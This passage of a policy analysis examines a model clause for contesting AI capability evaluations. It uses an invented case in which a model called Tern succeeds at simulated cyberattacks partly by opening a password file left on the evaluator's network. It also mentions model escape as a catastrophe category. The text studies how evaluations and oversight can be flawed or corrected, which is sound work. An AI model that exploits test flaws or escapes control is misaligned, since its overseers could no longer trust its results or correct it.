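The FRONTIER Act uses the same standard for a different purpose. Anyone who sues a licensed verifier over a death or serious injury must prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. That rule makes such lawsuits rare, so that more organisations will be willing to become verifiers. An evaluator doesn't need similar protection against corrections to its test results, because a correction doesn't require it to pay damages.

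#### No access to logs

This variation would also require the drafter to delete the rule about withheld evidence. Northmere could run its own tests, but it would have no reason to suspect a password that existed only on the evaluator's network. It could not produce evidence of a fault, so the result of 12 in 20 would stand.

A retest might even make Northmere's position worse. The verifier would use the same network with the password still on it, so Tern would probably succeed about 60 percent of the time again. If it succeeded in 24 of 40 new attempts, the combined result would be 36 of 60, and the mistaken finding would look better supported.

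#### An automatic stay

If Tern completed 28 of 40 runs, Northmere could appeal on 19 April and restore everyone's access to the tools the same day. If the court took nine months, the tools would remain available until January 2029, even though the model had scored above the threshold in two tests. Under the original clause, Northmere would first have to persuade a judge to suspend the restriction.

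Faster court review would help whichever side is right. The FRONTIER Act requires the court to set a timetable within 10 days after a developer sues over a final order. The court may overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Northmere would therefore get a quick hearing but might still find it hard to win.

#### A presumption about risk

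The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A simulated company network contains no patients and no real property, so even 40 successes in 40 runs would not show how many people a real attack would hurt.

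If the statute presumed that the evaluator's judgment of risk was correct, Northmere would have to disprove a prediction about attacks that have not happened. It could show that rival models have the same ability or that most companies have better defences, but the evaluator could answer that some companies do not. The evaluator might then keep a full ban in place, even though restricting one set of tools would remove most of the danger.

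The presumption could also protect an evaluator whose test had failed. After a retest result of 12 in 40, the evaluator could withdraw its original result but still claim that its overall judgment of danger was presumed correct. A legislature that wanted a presumption about risk would at least have to end it when the test result supporting it no longer holds.

### When an outsider contests a favourable finding

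Suppose instead that Tern completed only 7 of the original 20 runs, or 35 percent. The evaluator publishes a favourable finding on 6 March, and Northmere sells the model with all its tools. The confidence interval runs from about 18 to 57 percent, so Tern's true success rate could still be above the threshold.

A university team notices in the published list of runs that six of the failures ended within the same two minutes. It suspects that the simulated network crashed. If so, those runs did not fairly test Tern, and excluding them would leave 7 successes in 14 runs, or 50 percent.

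The model clause does not help the team, because it lets only the developer contest a finding and gives the logs only to the developer's expert. Northmere has no reason to complain. The statute needs another subsection:

> Anyone may contest a favourable finding by submitting evidence that the evaluator can check. The evaluator must answer with reasons within 30 days. If the evidence reveals a fault that could have changed the result, the presumption ends and the evaluator must arrange a retest by an outside body.

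The team files its evidence on 3 April. The evaluator checks its logs, finds the crash and confirms it on 3 May, the last day allowed. Since 7 of 14 meets the threshold, the evaluator also orders an interim restriction on the attack tools, which have by then been on sale for 58 days. An outside retest finishes on 19 May with 28 successes in 40, and the evaluator replaces the favourable finding with an adverse one.

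This subsection requires a retest because an ordinary hearing would work badly. The evaluator would have to prove that its favourable finding was right, and Northmere would support it. Only the university team would argue against the finding, and it would not have access to the full logs.

The FRONTIER Act would help the team less. A private verifier must send a supplemental report within seven days if it determines that an earlier favourable assessment is no longer valid, but it has no duty to answer an outsider's evidence. The public can report safety incidents to the Under Secretary, who must review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from anyone else. The bill also exempts the supporting materials from freedom of information requests.

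EU rules offer slightly more. The European Commission can reopen closed proceedings if its decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. If the proceedings began with a complaint from a company that builds on the model, the Commission must hear that company before closing them. A university team that only tests the model has no such right under the regulation.

### What the clause costs the evaluator

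The costs depend on how many findings developers dispute. These invented figures illustrate the scale. For each dispute, two engineers might spend two weeks preparing the logs and a working copy of the network, and one might spend three weeks supporting the retest. A lawyer and a manager might each spend five weeks on the hearing. That makes 17 weeks of staff time, or $85,000 at $5,000 a week. If the outside retest cost $400,000, each dispute would cost $485,000 in total.

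Twenty such disputes would cost about $9.7 million a year. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, that draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, so the disputes would use almost a tenth of it. Developers would pay for retests that confirmed the original finding, which would reduce CAISI's costs. Staff might be harder to find than money, because 20 disputes would occupy about seven people full-time, and the engineers among them would probably be those who build new tests.

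Northmere's dispute lasts 38 days if the evaluator withdraws the finding, which is longer than the government's whole review of a model under the June 2026 executive order. That voluntary review lasts 30 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The interim restriction, if it works, protects the public during the dispute, but the dispute leaves the evaluator less time for other models.

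The evaluator also has to show its simulated network to Northmere's expert and the verifier's staff. Confidentiality terms would reduce the risk of a leak, but a cautious evaluator would stop using that network for Northmere's later models. If each network takes months to build, a few disputes could exhaust the supply. The evaluator could prepare several versions from the start, with different layouts and vulnerabilities, and keep some unused. It would need to check that they were equally difficult, because otherwise switching versions could change which side of the threshold a model falls on.

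Storage should be a smaller burden. The FRONTIER Act would make verifiers keep their assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years, and an evaluator could keep its logs for the same period.

### What a regulator would object to

A regulator could complain that the presumption is hard to get and easy to lose. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that severe-risk evaluations in a proposed federal framework rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". An evaluator that cannot estimate its test's error rate would not get the presumption. An evaluator that did get it could still lose it, because a developer with good lawyers could study thousands of pages of logs until it found something wrong.

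The rule about affected runs prevents many trivial faults from defeating the presumption. If Tern had used the password in only one successful run, leaving out that run would have made the result 11 of 19, and the presumption would have survived. The rule works less well for a fault that may have affected every run, such as a time limit that was too generous, because leaving out all 20 runs leaves no results. Developers would have a strong reason to look for such faults.

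The tribunal should therefore insist on evidence that the fault could have helped the model, such as log entries or a few comparison runs, and reject an expert's bare assertion. Some weak challenges would still end the presumption, but the evaluator could still win the case using its results as ordinary evidence. If the results were sound, a rerun with a shorter time limit should confirm them.

### What a developer would object to

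Northmere's best objection is that it lost 38 days of sales because the evaluator forgot to delete a file, and the clause gives it no compensation. A developer would prefer that the government persuade a judge before imposing any restriction.

Anthropic has proposed such a rule. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft under which only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The government would have to foresee near-term harm above the FRONTIER Act's thresholds (50 people dead or badly hurt, or $1 billion in losses), caused by a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that these thresholds are high and that the draft comes from a company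 it would regulate.

Prior approval by a judge might not have helped Northmere much. On 6 March, the judge would have seen 12 successes in 20 runs, and nobody had yet found the password. An independent judge might have questioned the inference from a simulation to real damage, and Anthropic's high threshold would probably have blocked the order. But that threshold would also have protected Tern if the retest had produced 28 successes in 40 runs, unless the government had other evidence of a catastrophe.

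An easier improvement would be to require the evaluator to read the transcript of every successful run before it issues an adverse finding. In this case, the evaluator would have read 12 transcripts and seen Tern open the password file five times. It could then have deleted the file and repeated the test before restricting anything. The legislature could make this check one of the facts the evaluator must prove to obtain the presumption.
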